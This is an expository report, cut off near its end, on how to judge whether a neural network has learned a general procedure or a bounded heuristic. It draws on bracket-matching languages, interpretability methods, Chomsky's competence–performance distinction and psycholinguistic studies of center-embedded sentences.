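# How to tell whether a neural network has learned a general procedure or a bounded heuristic

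## General procedures, bounded heuristics and how networks are examined

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody writes down the method the trained network uses to get its answers. A network that adds numbers correctly, or picks the right verb after a complicated subject, may carry out a procedure that works for inputs of any size, or it may rely on rules that happen to hold for the inputs people usually try. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out which by looking inside the network. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines the field as studying the inner computations of networks and translating them into algorithms that people can understand.

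### One task and two methods

One example task is checking whether round, square and curly brackets match. A string is correct if every opening bracket has a later closing bracket of its own kind and no two pairs cross, so `([])` is correct and `([)]` is not.

The textbook method uses a stack, a memory in which the last item stored is the first taken out. The program reads the string from left to right and puts each opening bracket on the stack. At a closing bracket it looks at the top item, removes it if the kinds match, and rejects the string if they don't. If the stack is empty at the end, the string is correct. On `([])` the stack holds `(`, then `([`, then `(` again, then nothing, so the program accepts the string.

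Another program uses a table with one row for every sequence of brackets that can be open at once, up to a limit of two. With three kinds of bracket, the table has thirteen rows, with one for "nothing open", three for one open bracket and nine for two. Each row lists the next row for each symbol. On `([])`, the program moves from the "nothing open" row to the `(` row, then to the `([` row, back to the `(` row and back to the "nothing open" row. It also accepts the string.

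The two programs behave differently on `([{}])`. The stack grows to `([{`, then shrinks until it is empty. The table program reaches the row for `([`, reads a curly bracket and finds no entry, so it has to reject a correct string or guess. A tester who only tried strings with at most two brackets open at once would miss this difference, no matter how many or how long the strings were, because a string like `()[]{}()` can be extended indefinitely without nesting deeper than one level.

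Dyck-k is the set of all correctly nested strings over k kinds of bracket. The nesting depth at any point in a string is the number of brackets still open, which is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. In *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*, Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020) added a depth limit m and called the result Dyck-(k,m). A Dyck-k string belongs to Dyck-(k,m) if its nesting depth never exceeds m. So `([])` is in Dyck-(3,2), and `([{}])` is in Dyck-(3,3) but not in Dyck-(3,2).

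Brackets are a simplified but useful test case. Chomsky and Schützenberger proved that any context-free language (roughly, any language whose grammar builds phrases inside phrases) can be constructed from some Dyck-k. Ordinary sentences have a close counterpart to nested brackets in center embedding, where one clause sits in the middle of another. In "the rat the cat chased escaped", a reader has to remember "the rat" until reaching its verb, "escaped", much as a stack holds an open bracket. Hewitt and colleagues cite corpus work in which center embedding rarely goes deeper than three levels. Ordinary text therefore contains few inputs on which a stack and a modest table would give different answers.

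### What a system computes and how it computes it

Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, apply neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis for information-processing systems to trained networks. The level of computational theory describes the function a system computes, meaning which output goes with which input. The level of representation and algorithm describes the procedure, meaning how the system encodes its inputs and what steps it takes. The level of implementation describes the physical or software medium that carries out those steps. For brackets, the function maps each string to "correct" or "incorrect", the stack method is one procedure for computing it, and the medium can be a laptop or pencil and paper.

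Many procedures can compute the same function. Another way to check brackets is to cross out any opening bracket and closing bracket of the same kind that stand side by side in that order, and repeat until no such pair remains. The string is correct if nothing is left. This turns `([{}])` into `([])`, then `()`, then nothing. It gives the same answer as the stack procedure on every string, but it works from the inside outwards and never stores a list of open brackets. With only one kind of bracket, a counter would be enough.

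Applying the middle level to a trained network takes work. Davies and Khakzar point out that anyone can call the network's internal activity "the representation" and the pass from input to output "the algorithm". Those labels fit every network, so they don't tell us whether this one contains a stack, a table or something else.

Accurate output doesn't settle whether a network has learned a general procedure or a bounded heuristic. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained thirty recurrent networks, which read their input one symbol at a time, to track whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All thirty reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then replaced the activity of chosen units with activity from a different input to find the smallest set of units that carried the odd-or-even value. That set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen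 and four in the remaining one. This alone shows only a difference in implementation, since all thirty could still follow the same procedure of flipping a value whenever a one arrives.

For a second result in the same paper, he and colleagues built a recurrent network and a feed-forward chain. At the delay at which both respond, their outputs depend on the inputs in exactly the same way, so no number of trials that set the input and read the output at that delay could tell them apart. Recording a single interior unit distinguished them at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

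A tester who chooses inputs well can still learn something from behaviour about how a network works. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) grant that success on a task does not reveal how a model carries it out, but recommend studying edge cases and patterns of breakdown, which can point to particular algorithms. For example, a depth-two table should fail abruptly at depth three whatever the length of the string, while a program that stores whole strings should fail on unfamiliar ones, even shallow ones.

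### Why "general" cannot mean "never fails"

If a general method had to get every input right, every physical system would be ruled out before anyone ran an experiment. A network of d units, each stored with p bits, can be in at most 2^(dp) different states, as Hewitt and colleagues note, but recognizing Dyck-k requires remembering arbitrarily many open brackets. Laptops and people also have limited memory.

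A table that covers depth three has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 rows. Like a stack with room for three items, it accepts `([{}])` and fails on `([{()}])`. If both programs reject every input that exceeds their limit, they compute the same function, so no test of their answers can tell them apart.

The programs differ in how they are organised. The stack program has one rule for opening brackets and one for closing brackets, and neither rule refers to depth. With a fourth slot and no other change, it handles depth four. The table program gains nothing from space for more rows until somebody fills in 81 new ones. This suggests an extra-memory test, in which a system is given more working memory, without being taught the task again, to see whether its range extends.

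In the rest of this report, a general procedure is a step-by-step method that is correct for every input of a given kind, *given enough memory and time*. A bounded heuristic is a rule or set of rules that is correct only within some limit of depth, length, range or typical content. The three-slot stack carries out a general procedure with little memory, and the forty-row table is a bounded heuristic, although their answers never differ. Linguists make a related distinction between competence, the rule system they attribute to a speaker, and performance, what the speaker manages on a given occasion.

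A network's size can also be a clue. A table has 1 + k + … + k^m rows, so each extra level of depth multiplies its size by about k, whereas a stack needs only one more slot. Hewitt and colleagues consider a vocabulary of 100,000 bracket kinds with a depth limit of three. By exact count, the table would have about 10^15 rows, and their looser bound for a network with a separate unit for each state is 10^20 units. They also prove that an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, can simulate the necessary stack with 150 units. A network of practical size that had mastered such a language could not be using one unit per row.

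Researchers have long disputed whether the extra-memory test makes sense for neural networks. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) compared networks with the Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes on a tape. A Turing machine can be given more tape without changing its program, but adding units to a network changes the connections among its units, which on their view makes it a different machine. They concluded that such networks cannot have expandable memory and so cannot support capacities that are unlimited in principle.

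The point applies to the stacks of Hewitt and colleagues, where a deeper stack needs new units and new weights. But those weights can repeat the pattern of the existing ones, so "the same rules with one more slot" seems a fair description of the change. A transformer, the type of network described below, complicates the argument further because it keeps a record for every word it has read, so its memory grows with the text while its weights stay fixed. Anyone who applies the test to a network therefore first has to say which part counts as memory and which as rules, and others may dispute that choice.

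Fodor and Pylyshyn also argue that the idealisation is useful because it makes the theorist separate the method from the resources available at the moment and rules out tricks such as storing every input-output pair.

### Three contrasts that people run together

Discussions of whether a network "really" does a task often conflate three contrasts: general versus bounded, exact versus approximate, and computed versus memorised. Methods for the bracket task can combine these properties in several ways.

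| Method | Where it applies | Errors there | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack with ample memory | any depth | none | computed |
| Stack that misreads one comparison in a thousand | any depth | a few, more on long strings | computed |
| Table for depth two | depth two or less | none | computed from thirteen stored rows |
| List of all correct strings up to eight symbols | eight symbols or fewer | none | looked up |
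| Counting openings and closings, ignoring kind | any depth | accepts `([)]` | computed |

The depth-two table causes the most trouble in practice. It contains no list of strings, and it will correctly classify even a new string of a million symbols, provided the depth never exceeds two. So when a network succeeds on new inputs, a researcher can conclude that it has not simply memorised whole inputs, but not that its method is general.

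Errors are also easy to misread. The unreliable stack carries out a general procedure even though it makes mistakes at every depth. The counting rule runs on strings of any size, but it is a heuristic because it relies on typical content and gives the right answer only if brackets of different kinds never get mixed up.

Fodor and Pylyshyn contrast knowing a language with memorising a phrase book. A traveller can learn one entry in a phrase book without knowing the next, but someone who knows English and understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Scattered failures among closely related inputs therefore suggest that a network is looking up memorised answers.

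A network can compute the exact result of a long step-by-step process in far fewer steps than the process takes. Automata theorists call this a shortcut, and it is not necessarily a heuristic.

### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, whose standard design Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. A series of layers then updates these lists. In each layer, attention first moves information between tokens. Each of several attention heads calculates how much weight a token should give to the others and copies information across accordingly. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms each token's list separately, using a large set of simple units called neurons. If h is the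 stream on entry to a layer, the layer computes h′ = h + Attn(h) and passes on h′ + MLP(h′). Because every component adds its output to the stream, researchers can study the components' contributions one at a time.

A transformer with thirty layers applies thirty rounds of processing to each token, whether the brackets are nested two deep or twenty deep. It gets further passes only by writing out intermediate text, one pass for each token it writes. The stack program works through the symbols one at a time, so a transformer that matched brackets by a general method within a single pass would have to organise the work differently.

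Researchers describe what they find inside a network in terms of circuits. A circuit is the subset of the network's parts, with the connections between them, that they say carries out a given task. It shows where a computation happens. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats finding the circuit and interpreting it as two distinct phases. A claim about general procedures needs both, because a diagram of six attention heads, for example, doesn't show whether they implement a stack or a table.

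A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some quantity, such as the current nesting depth, from the network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. For this reason, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, would use probes only to generate hypotheses. Davies and Khakzar also discuss the concern that a powerful probe can learn the task by itself, so that its accuracy reflects the probe more than the network.

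Ablation removes the activity of one part of a network, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average. If performance drops, the network was probably relying on that part, though a damaged network may also behave oddly for unrelated reasons.

Activation patching replaces the activity of one part of a network with that part's activity on another input. Sharkey and colleagues use the prompts "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". A researcher copies activity from the Italian run into the French one and checks whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. The parts that change the answer carry information that differs between the prompts. The method doesn't reveal what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. For bracket matching, one could copy a part's activity from a run on `({` into a run on `([` and see whether the predicted closing bracket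 changes from square to curly. If it does, that part carries the type of the innermost open bracket, at least at depth two.

Faithfulness is the share of a network's behaviour that a circuit still reproduces when researchers replace the activity of everything outside it. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically accounts for 60 to 80% of the variance in behaviour, and the parts left out may handle edge cases. This is a serious gap here because deeply nested inputs may be such edge cases. Sharkey and colleagues add that the score depends on how researchers replace the outside activity, and that a circuit can match the network well on average but badly on individual inputs.

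All these tools run on a finite sample of inputs, and more than one explanation may fit their results. But a general procedure is by definition correct far beyond any sample. What evidence can distinguish a network that carries out a general procedure from one that relies on bounded heuristics? When is a researcher who has looked inside a network justified in claiming to have found a general procedure?

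## Why linguists credit limited speakers with an unlimited grammar

Linguists faced the same question about people long before anyone trained a language model. People have finite brains and lose track of a sentence with only two clauses nested inside the main one. Yet linguists who follow Noam Chomsky hold that English speakers know rules that allow nesting to any depth.

The best-known example starts with "the rat ate the malt". Adding a clause to identify the rat gives "the rat the cat killed ate the malt", and adding another to identify the cat gives "the rat the cat the dog chased killed ate the malt". Most readers have to stop and work out that a dog chased a cat, the cat killed a rat and the rat ate the malt. Hardt's *Sparks of Pure Competence in LLMs* (2025) recounts that Chomsky and colleagues admitted in 1963 that the sentence is confusing and improbable, but still called it "perfectly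 grammatical".

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, Chomsky (1965) treats grammaticality as a matter of competence and acceptability as a matter of performance. He calls a sentence "acceptable" only if people find it natural and understand it immediately, without analysing it on paper. The rat sentence is barely acceptable, but it counts as grammatical because it gets its meaning from the same rules as the one-clause version.

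### From shallow nesting to an unlimited rule

Chomsky's book and an earlier handbook chapter, Miller and Chomsky's *Finitary Models of Language Users* (1963), together argue roughly as follows:

1. Speakers easily produce and understand sentences with one clause nested inside another, including sentences that are new to them.
2. The simplest rule that covers those sentences has no depth limit.
3. Limited memory, for which there is separate evidence, explains why speakers fail on deeper nesting.
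4. The unlimited rule is therefore part of what speakers know, and memory restricts how far they can use it.

The conclusion that speakers have an unlimited grammar is an inference to the best explanation, not a deduction, so its strength depends on how poorly rival explanations account for the evidence. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (Ziv, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes the study of human language in general as inference to the best explanation.

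Nearly everyone agrees that speakers can handle shallow nesting, but this doesn't show that their grammar has no depth limit. Miller and Chomsky note that people can understand an unlimited variety of new sentences, which rules out a stored list. It doesn't rule out a depth limit, since the depth-two bracket table also accepts an unlimited variety of new strings. Deep nesting is also so rare in ordinary language that children hear almost nothing that would distinguish a limit of three from no limit. The case for an unlimited grammar therefore depends heavily on the claim about simplicity.

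One rule produces all the nesting in the rat sentences. A noun phrase can be "the" plus a noun ("the dog"), or "the" plus a noun, another noun phrase and a verb ("the cat the dog chased"). Because the second form contains a noun phrase, the rule can apply to its own output any number of times.

A grammar that allowed only one nested clause would need two kinds of noun phrase: one that contains no clause, and one whose clause contains only noun phrases of the first kind. A limit of two nested clauses would require three kinds. Other constructions also nest, such as "if … then" and "either … or", and the grammar would have to copy their rules. With ten such constructions and a limit of three levels, it would need about thirty nesting rules instead of ten.

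That is clumsier but hardly prohibitive. Other bounded devices are much worse. Miller and Chomsky consider one that predicts each word from the k words before it. With a vocabulary of D words, it can need as many as D^k probabilities. In one of their ordinary example sentences, the verb "are" comes fifteen words after its subject, "people". A device that looked back fifteen words, with a vocabulary of only 1,000, could need 10^45 probabilities. How much simpler the unlimited rule is therefore depends on which bounded device it is compared with.

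The simplest alternative keeps the original rules and adds one general condition, such as "no more than two nested clauses at a time". Some linguists have written such a limit into the grammar. Chomsky argues in *Aspects* that limiting how often a rule can reapply would not exclude the difficult sentences, because a sentence can become unacceptable through several different rules that each apply only once. A limit that did exclude them would have to refer to the structure of the whole sentence. This argument rules out a separate limit on each rule, but not a single limit on total depth, which would add only one number to the grammar.

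So a rule with a built-in limit can be almost as simple as one without. The better objection to it comes from the way people fail. Ziv and colleagues point out that "John ate apple the" is simply wrong, whereas multiply nested sentences are hard to process and get harder with each level. The difficulty also changes when a pronoun replaces the innermost noun, as in "the rat the cat I chased killed ate the malt". A fixed limit would fall at the same depth with or without the pronoun, and it wouldn't explain why difficulty increases before that depth.

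In the 1950s Chomsky defended the assumption that a language has infinitely many sentences largely because it simplified the description of the language. A simple description is useful to linguists, but it describes what speakers know only if children also tend to settle on the simpler rule. Chomsky later made the stronger claim that every speaker has internalised a grammar. *Aspects* nevertheless warns that a grammar describes the knowledge speakers and hearers draw on, and is not a model of how they use it.

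### Why memory should make nesting hard

Miller and Chomsky assume only that the listener has finite memory and takes in a sentence once, from beginning to end. In the rat sentence, three nouns arrive before any verb, so the listener has to remember "the rat" and "the cat" while processing "the dog". The same three events are easy to follow in "the dog chased the cat that killed the rat that ate the malt", because the listener can process each clause before the next one begins.

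The memory explanation therefore predicts which long sentences will be hard. Miller and Chomsky compare "that the fact that he left was unfortunate is obvious" with "it is obvious that it was unfortunate that he left". The two have the same content and length, but the second is much easier to understand. If length or the number of clauses caused the difficulty, rearranging the clauses would help far less.

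They also describe a mechanical procedure for building a listener of this kind. Given a grammar G and a number m, the procedure produces a finite device that finds the structure G assigns to a sentence, provided that structure has at most m levels of self-embedding. (A phrase is self-embedded when it sits inside a phrase of its own type, with material on both sides.) The number m measures the device's computing space, and raising it lets the device handle more deeply embedded sentences without changing G. No device with bounded memory can do better at recovering the structures G assigns.

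The construction answers the complaint that a finite device containing an unlimited grammar is an incoherent idea, but it doesn't show that people are built this way. Miller and Chomsky call their assumption that the listener's grammar is context-free "surely false", although they expect the conclusions about nesting to hold under a more realistic grammar.

One of their examples is a grammar in which a phrase S can be "c", or "a" followed by an S, or an S followed by "b". It generates any number of a's, then one c, then any number of b's. A tiny automaton can recognise all these strings, since it only has to check the order of the letters. But the grammar also assigns structures to the strings. In one structure for "aacbb", an a and a b enclose the c, and another a and b enclose the result. No finite device can recover every such structure. A network can therefore accept exactly the right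 strings without representing them as the grammar does, and testing only which strings it accepts won't reveal the difference.

### Multiplication in the head and on paper

Miller and Chomsky use arithmetic as a comparison to defend the distinction between knowing rules and applying them. Someone who knows the rules of arithmetic perfectly may still be unable to do many calculations in their head.

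The usual way to multiply 47 by 86 is to multiply 47 by 6 to get 282, multiply 47 by 80 to get 3,760, and add the results to get 4,042. Many people who know this method forget the 282 while they work out the 3,760 in their heads. With a pencil, they can write down the 282 and carry on. The paper only stores a number for them. They already know how to multiply, and can go on to ten-digit numbers without another lesson.

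Miller and Chomsky then imagine two devices, F and F*. F contains the rules of arithmetic but has enough memory for only some calculations. F* is designed to do only those calculations. The two give the same answers, but F can improve "without additional instruction" if it gets more memory, while F* can do more only if someone redesigns it. They draw the same contrast between M, which stores a full grammar but can work through only some of its sentences, and M*, which is designed for just those sentences.

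This is the source of the extra-memory test. A system that passes it resembles F or M. Miller and Chomsky even claim that only F and M are psychologically relevant, because only they explain why people do better with memory aids.

A system that improves when given more memory may still lack an unlimited rule. Suppose it contains a table that works for brackets nested up to five deep, but has only enough memory to track two open brackets. With more memory, it will improve from depth two to depth five and then stop. A researcher who tested only up to depth four would wrongly conclude that it has an unlimited rule. Adding memory several times and checking for a further gain each time helps, but researchers can test only finitely many additions. A claim about *all* depths has to rest on how the rules are organised, and in particular on the absence of any reference to depth.

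### What the extra-memory test takes for granted

The test assumes that the aid provides only storage. Blank paper meets this condition for multiplication, but a printed multiplication table does not. With sentences, it is easier to give too much help. Putting brackets around each clause of the rat sentence gives the reader most of the answer, and so does showing a worked example first.

It also assumes that the person uses the same method on paper as in their head. A person might work out 25 × 12 mentally by tripling 100, since four 25s make 100, yet use long multiplication on paper. Success on paper would then show that this person knows long multiplication, but it would be little evidence of how they do mental arithmetic, which might depend on tricks for convenient numbers.

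Readers may similarly switch methods when given a nested sentence. With a pencil, a reader can find the first verb, pair it with the two nearest nouns, cross out that verb and its subject, and repeat. Like the crossing-out method for brackets, this works at any depth. But a reader could arrive at it by treating the sentence as a puzzle, so success would show that the reader has a general procedure for solving such puzzles. Ordinary listening might still rely on something more limited.

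A researcher can look for signs of whether paper only relieves memory or lets people switch to a new method. If it only relieves memory, people should improve at once, without first having to work out a technique. A little extra storage should let them handle a little extra depth, and their errors at the new limit should resemble those at the old one. A sudden jump from depth one to perfect accuracy at every depth would suggest a new method. None of these signs is conclusive, but together they make one explanation more likely than the other.

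*Multilinear Grammar* (2016) places the memory limit inside the grammar. On this account, ordinary speech uses simple patterns that need only a small, fixed working memory, and speakers create center-embedded clauses by moving a pattern from the end of a sentence to its middle. Its defenders see no reason to posit a separate competence grammar with unlimited memory. They agree with linguists who do posit one that writing and rehearsed speech help people use center embedding by giving them extra memory and time. The two sides disagree about whether the extra memory and time let people use more of a rule they already have or stretch a more limited one.

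A negative result, in which more memory doesn't improve performance, is even harder to interpret. Paper won't help a person who can't write, even if they know the rules of arithmetic well. Removing a memory limit may also expose another constraint, such as limited attention. Failure to improve counts against a general procedure only if there is reason to think the system could use the extra memory.

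The comparison is convincing for arithmetic because everyone has seen paper help. Miller and Chomsky assume that it also helps with sentences, and cite no experiment. *Observations With Self-Embedded Sentences Using Written Aids NICHD* (Craun and Freedle, 1969) examined the question, starting from earlier reports that people often reject self-embedded sentences as ungrammatical and cannot recover their meaning. Psychologists later cited the paper as evidence that written aids and time to rehearse may improve performance somewhat, and cited other work in which teaching people the construction did little for comprehension. This difference is in the direction Miller and Chomsky would predict, but the reported benefit of written aids is much smaller than the benefit of a pencil for multiplication.

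### When "performance limit" becomes an excuse

The distinction between competence and performance can be used to excuse any error, because a system's defender can always reply that it knows the rule and that something interfered. One could credit the depth-two table with an unlimited grammar and blame its failures at depth three on poor memory. If no possible failure would count against the claim, calling the system competent means only that it succeeds on shallow inputs.

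A researcher who attributes failures to a limit needs evidence of that limit from somewhere other than those failures. Miller and Chomsky refer to Miller's earlier work on short-term memory, which found surprisingly tight limits on how much people can hold while processing information. That evidence would stand even if no language had nested clauses. The limit should also predict which inputs cause trouble, as it does for the rearranged sentences, and easing it should reduce the trouble. A claimed limit that fails all three tests describes the failure without explaining it.

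Specific claims about memory can be refuted, which counts in their favour. The linguist Victor Yngve proposed that speakers build a sentence from its largest phrases downwards and have to remember every phrase they have postponed. If so, structures that branch to the left, such as "John's brother's father's uncle", should cause trouble. Miller and Chomsky reply that such structures are easy to understand, and that Yngve would need examples of sentences that are unintelligible because of left-branching or many phrases side by side, without any nesting. Such examples are hard to find, so on their reading the evidence counts against Yngve's account.

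Their own version also leaves something unexplained. They observe that nesting a phrase inside another of the same type seems harder than an equal amount of nesting with different types, and a fixed limit on the number of items in memory doesn't explain the difference. The account needs a further assumption, such as that people confuse similar items, and separate evidence for that assumption. Otherwise, linguists could fit the theory to any new result by adding another limit.

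Gradually increasing difficulty doesn't prove that memory is responsible either. A learner who has met many sentences with one nested clause, a few with two and almost none with three might also do steadily worse as nesting deepens, simply from lack of practice. Christiansen (1994), in *Infinite Languages, Finite Minds*, argued against separating competence from performance and proposed recurrent networks as models of people's limited ability. Experiments on human readers are a natural way to compare the two accounts. For now, the case for an unlimited rule is reasonable but far from proved. It is best supported by evidence about which kinds of sentences cause trouble, and weakened most by the lack of a large, clear improvement when people get memory aids.

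### Does the distinction apply to neural networks?

The dispute over networks began as a dispute about people. In 2023 the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi proposed that large language models are serious theories of human linguistic cognition, and better than any produced by generative linguistics, the tradition Chomsky founded. Katzir (2023) replied in *Why large language models are poor theories of human linguistic cognition*, and one of his several objections concerns the competence-performance distinction. According to Katzir, Piantadosi sees no problem in using models that lack this distinction as theories of people.

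Katzir objects that people and models fail for different reasons. A person who misunderstands a center-embedded sentence knows how center embedding works but runs short of processing resources, and often succeeds when given more time. A person who makes an agreement error will often correct it on rereading. According to Katzir, a language model's behaviour directly reflects its competence, so when it misreads a sentence, the error comes from a gap in its knowledge and extra time doesn't help. Katzir illustrated the point with GPT-3.5, because GPT-4 already seemed to handle such sentences in general. Ziv and colleagues repeated the objection in 2026, writing that there is no reason to expect more time or working memory to change how models behave on center embedding.

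If human errors come from a shortage of memory and a model's errors come from faulty rules, then similar error rates don't make the two systems alike, and Katzir's argument that language models are poor theories of *people* has real force against Piantadosi. But the argument doesn't rule out that a network has learned a rule and fails to apply it for lack of resources. Some machines do fail this way. A pocket calculator adds correctly until the answer no longer fits its display, and the three-slot stack is another example. Whether a particular network is organised similarly has to be determined by examining that network.

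Ziv and colleagues allow for this. They say that the inner workings of language models are mostly opaque, and that interpretability research might eventually uncover a notion of grammatical correctness in them that is separate from the likelihood of the next word. Such research might also find a rule and, separately, whatever restricts its use. In *Language Models as Models of Language*, Millière (2024) also thinks it is premature to use the distinction to dismiss language models. He argues that experiments that control a model's training data and intervene on its internal activity could constrain hypotheses about competence.

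The claim that more time wouldn't help has also become harder to defend. Letting a transformer write intermediate text is roughly like giving a person pencil and paper. In *Comprehension Without Competence*, Zhang (2025) cites a proof that intermediate steps let a transformer of fixed depth solve a larger class of problems, and notes that models that reason at length before answering perform better. Zhang nonetheless describes such steps as a way around the models' limitations. When a person does better with pencil and paper, Miller and Chomsky take the improvement as evidence of knowledge the person already had. Anyone who thinks the same improvement in a network only compensates for a limitation needs to explain why the two cases differ.

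A fair comparison gives people and networks similar conditions. Letting people reread a sentence, practise and take notes would make the comparison misleading if the network had to answer in one pass. Both also need to understand the task, but helping them with it is different from giving them extra memory. Hardt found that worked examples in the prompt greatly improved GPT-4's answers about nested clauses. The examples may have shown the model what kind of answer to give, which is compatible with Miller and Chomsky's condition about instruction, or how to find the answer, which is not.

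Writing intermediate text may change a model's method, just as using paper may change a person's. The model may have learned from its training data how people analyse sentences in writing, and may follow that method only when it writes out its steps. The model and its notes would then carry out a general procedure, while a single pass might still depend on bounded heuristics. One useful control would have the model write the same amount of irrelevant text. If that helped as much as written analysis, the benefit would come from the additional processing rather than from anything recorded in the text.

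A fair test must also accept methods that people don't use. Crossing out matching brackets is a general procedure even if no listener understands speech that way. Piantadosi and Katzir, who are arguing about theories of human language, care whether a network resembles a person, but a network can be quite unlike a person and still answer correctly at every nesting depth its memory allows.

Networks don't always deserve the benefit of the doubt, however. Zhang describes models that correctly explained how to compare decimals and then said that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Comparing two such short numbers takes very little memory, so it isn't credible that the models knew the procedure but lacked the memory to apply it. Chomsky warned that speakers' reports about their own knowledge can be wrong and that people usually can't state the rules they follow. A network's ability to recite a method is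 similarly weak evidence that it used that method. Zhang attributes such failures to permanent limits of the architecture, but tests on models such as LLaMA 2, GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4 can't support so broad a claim.

The argument from simplicity applies less easily to networks than the argument from memory. We can't assume that a network prefers a rule without an arbitrary limit, though it may be reasonable to suppose that a child does. Katzir reports experiments in which networks trained by backpropagation, the standard method of adjusting weights to reduce error, did poorly on patterns that require matching counts, such as equal numbers of a's and c's. When Katzir and colleagues instead trained networks to minimise the combined length of a description of the network and a description of the data, the networks found perfect solutions to patterns that the standard method had missed. The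 simple general rule was available in both cases, and the training method determined whether the network found it.

Researchers can interfere with a network's suspected memory directly and leave everything else in place, which Miller and Chomsky could not do with people. Suppose a network matches brackets correctly to depth five, and a few of its parts appear to store the open brackets. A researcher could disable some of that storage and retest the network. If the network has a general rule with limited memory, it should still succeed on shallow strings but fail on deep ones, making the same errors it used to make at depth six. If it has separate rules for separate depths, the depths at which it fails should depend on which parts were disabled, and it might fail at depth two but still succeed at depth four.

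## Experiments on how people process nested clauses

Proponents of an unlimited grammar attribute people's failures on deep nesting to limited memory. Psychologists have tested that claim since the 1960s, mostly with depth-two sentences like "the rat the cat the dog chased killed ate the malt", which has two clauses nested inside the main one.

### Remembering and pairing words

Miller and Isard (1964) were the first to document how hard nested sentences are to remember. They compared them with right-branching sentences, which put each new clause at the end, as in "the dog chased the cat that killed the rat". Recall dropped sharply once a sentence had more than one embedded clause. *The language faculty that wasn't* (Christiansen and Chater, 2015) lists studies in which English speakers read depth-two sentences aloud with the intonation of a list of random words, paraphrased them badly and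 judged them ungrammatical. Speakers of French, German, Spanish, Hebrew, Japanese and Korean have comparable trouble.

These comparisons can't show that memory is responsible, because nested and right-branching sentences also differ in grammar. In *Sentence comprehension and memory for embedded structure*, Larkin and Burns (1977) therefore tested nested pairing without grammar. They had 79 students listen to lists and pair the first item with the last, the second with the second to last, and so on. For the digits 7, 2, 9, 4, the correct pairs are 7 with 4 and 2 with 9. Some students heard only digits, some heard letters followed by digits, and some heard nouns followed by verbs. Another group heard nested sentences, such as "the wall that the tapestry that the curator viewed covered crumbled", and had to break them into simple ones ("the curator viewed the tapestry", and so on). A four-item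 list corresponds to a sentence with one embedding, and a six-item list to a sentence with two.

The students who heard sentences did about as well as those who paired bare nouns and verbs, and the difference was not statistically significant at any length. At two embeddings, 55% of the words recalled from sentences were in correct pairs, compared with 62% for bare nouns and verbs and 84% for digits. With short lists, students almost always remembered the items but sometimes paired them incorrectly.

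A task without any grammar produces much of the same difficulty, which is the kind of independent evidence the memory explanation needs. But the task may not reflect ordinary comprehension. Students misinterpreted nearly 15% of the sentences with only one embedding, and Larkin and Burns suggest that in conversation people also rely on context, expectations and stress. The experiment also doesn't show what kind of rule the students' memory was restricting.

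### Which nested sentences people produce

Karlsson (2007), in *Constraints on multiple center-embedding of clauses*, analysed 119 genuine examples with more than one level of nesting, from English, Finnish, French, German, Latin, Swedish and Danish. No written example went deeper than three levels, and speech contained practically no examples of multiple nesting. Karlsson, as quoted by Hardt, describes even written depth three and spoken depth two as "almost non-existent" in ordinary use.

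Most of the nested clauses in Karlsson's examples were relative clauses that identified the subject of the surrounding clause. In the rat sentence, each nested clause describes a noun that is the object of that clause's verb. Karlsson found no examples of this pattern, although linguists have argued about it for decades.

A corpus records what people choose to say, which may be much less than they could understand. If deep nesting takes a lot of effort, speakers will avoid it whether the rule they know is unlimited or limited. Comparing speech with writing is more informative. Writers have paper and time, and they nest more deeply than speakers, as we would expect under the extra-memory test if people know a general rule. But Karlsson traces multiple nesting to a literary style that began with Aristotle, Cicero and Livy. Writers may have learned the deeper patterns from other writers, so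 extra memory may not be the only reason they nest more deeply.

### Counting the load word by word

In 1998 the psycholinguist Edward Gibson proposed the Syntactic Prediction Locality Theory to explain why some nested sentences are harder to process than others. According to the theory, readers use effort both to hold unfinished clauses in memory and to link a word to an earlier word that it depends on. Linking takes more effort when the sentence has introduced more new people, things and events between the two words.

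The table applies a simplified version to the rat sentence. Each noun and verb counts as one new item. A link's score is the number of new items after the earlier word, up to and including the current word. For instance, "dog", "chased" and "killed" all come after "cat", so the link between "killed" and "cat" has a score of 3.

| Word | Clauses waiting for a verb | Links made at this word | Linking cost |
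|---|---|---|---|
| the rat | 1 | none | 0 |
| the cat | 2 | none | 0 |
| the dog | 3 | none | 0 |
| chased | 2 | dog (1), cat (2) | 3 |
| killed | 1 | cat (3), rat (4) | 7 |
| ate | 0 | rat (5) | 5 |
| the malt | 0 | ate (1) | 1 |

Memory is fullest at "dog", and linking is hardest at "killed", the middle verb. The total linking cost is 16. The right-branching version, "the dog chased the cat that killed the rat that ate the malt", has the same six links, but each costs 1, for a total of 6. (Gibson's own formula for holding costs is more elaborate. The cost of each expected verb grows as new items arrive, and the main verb is free because every sentence needs one.)

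The theory also explains why the sentence gets easier when "I" replaces "the dog". The pronoun introduces nobody new, so it adds nothing to the distances. The predicted difficulty at "killed" falls from 7 to 5, and the total falls from 16 to 12.

Grodner and Gibson (2005) tested how hard it is for readers to link related words in a sentence. They ran two self-paced reading experiments, in which people press a button to see the next part of a sentence. The sentences were unambiguous, so that choosing between interpretations would not slow readers. Such studies found that reading becomes harder as the distance between a verb and the words that depend on it grows.

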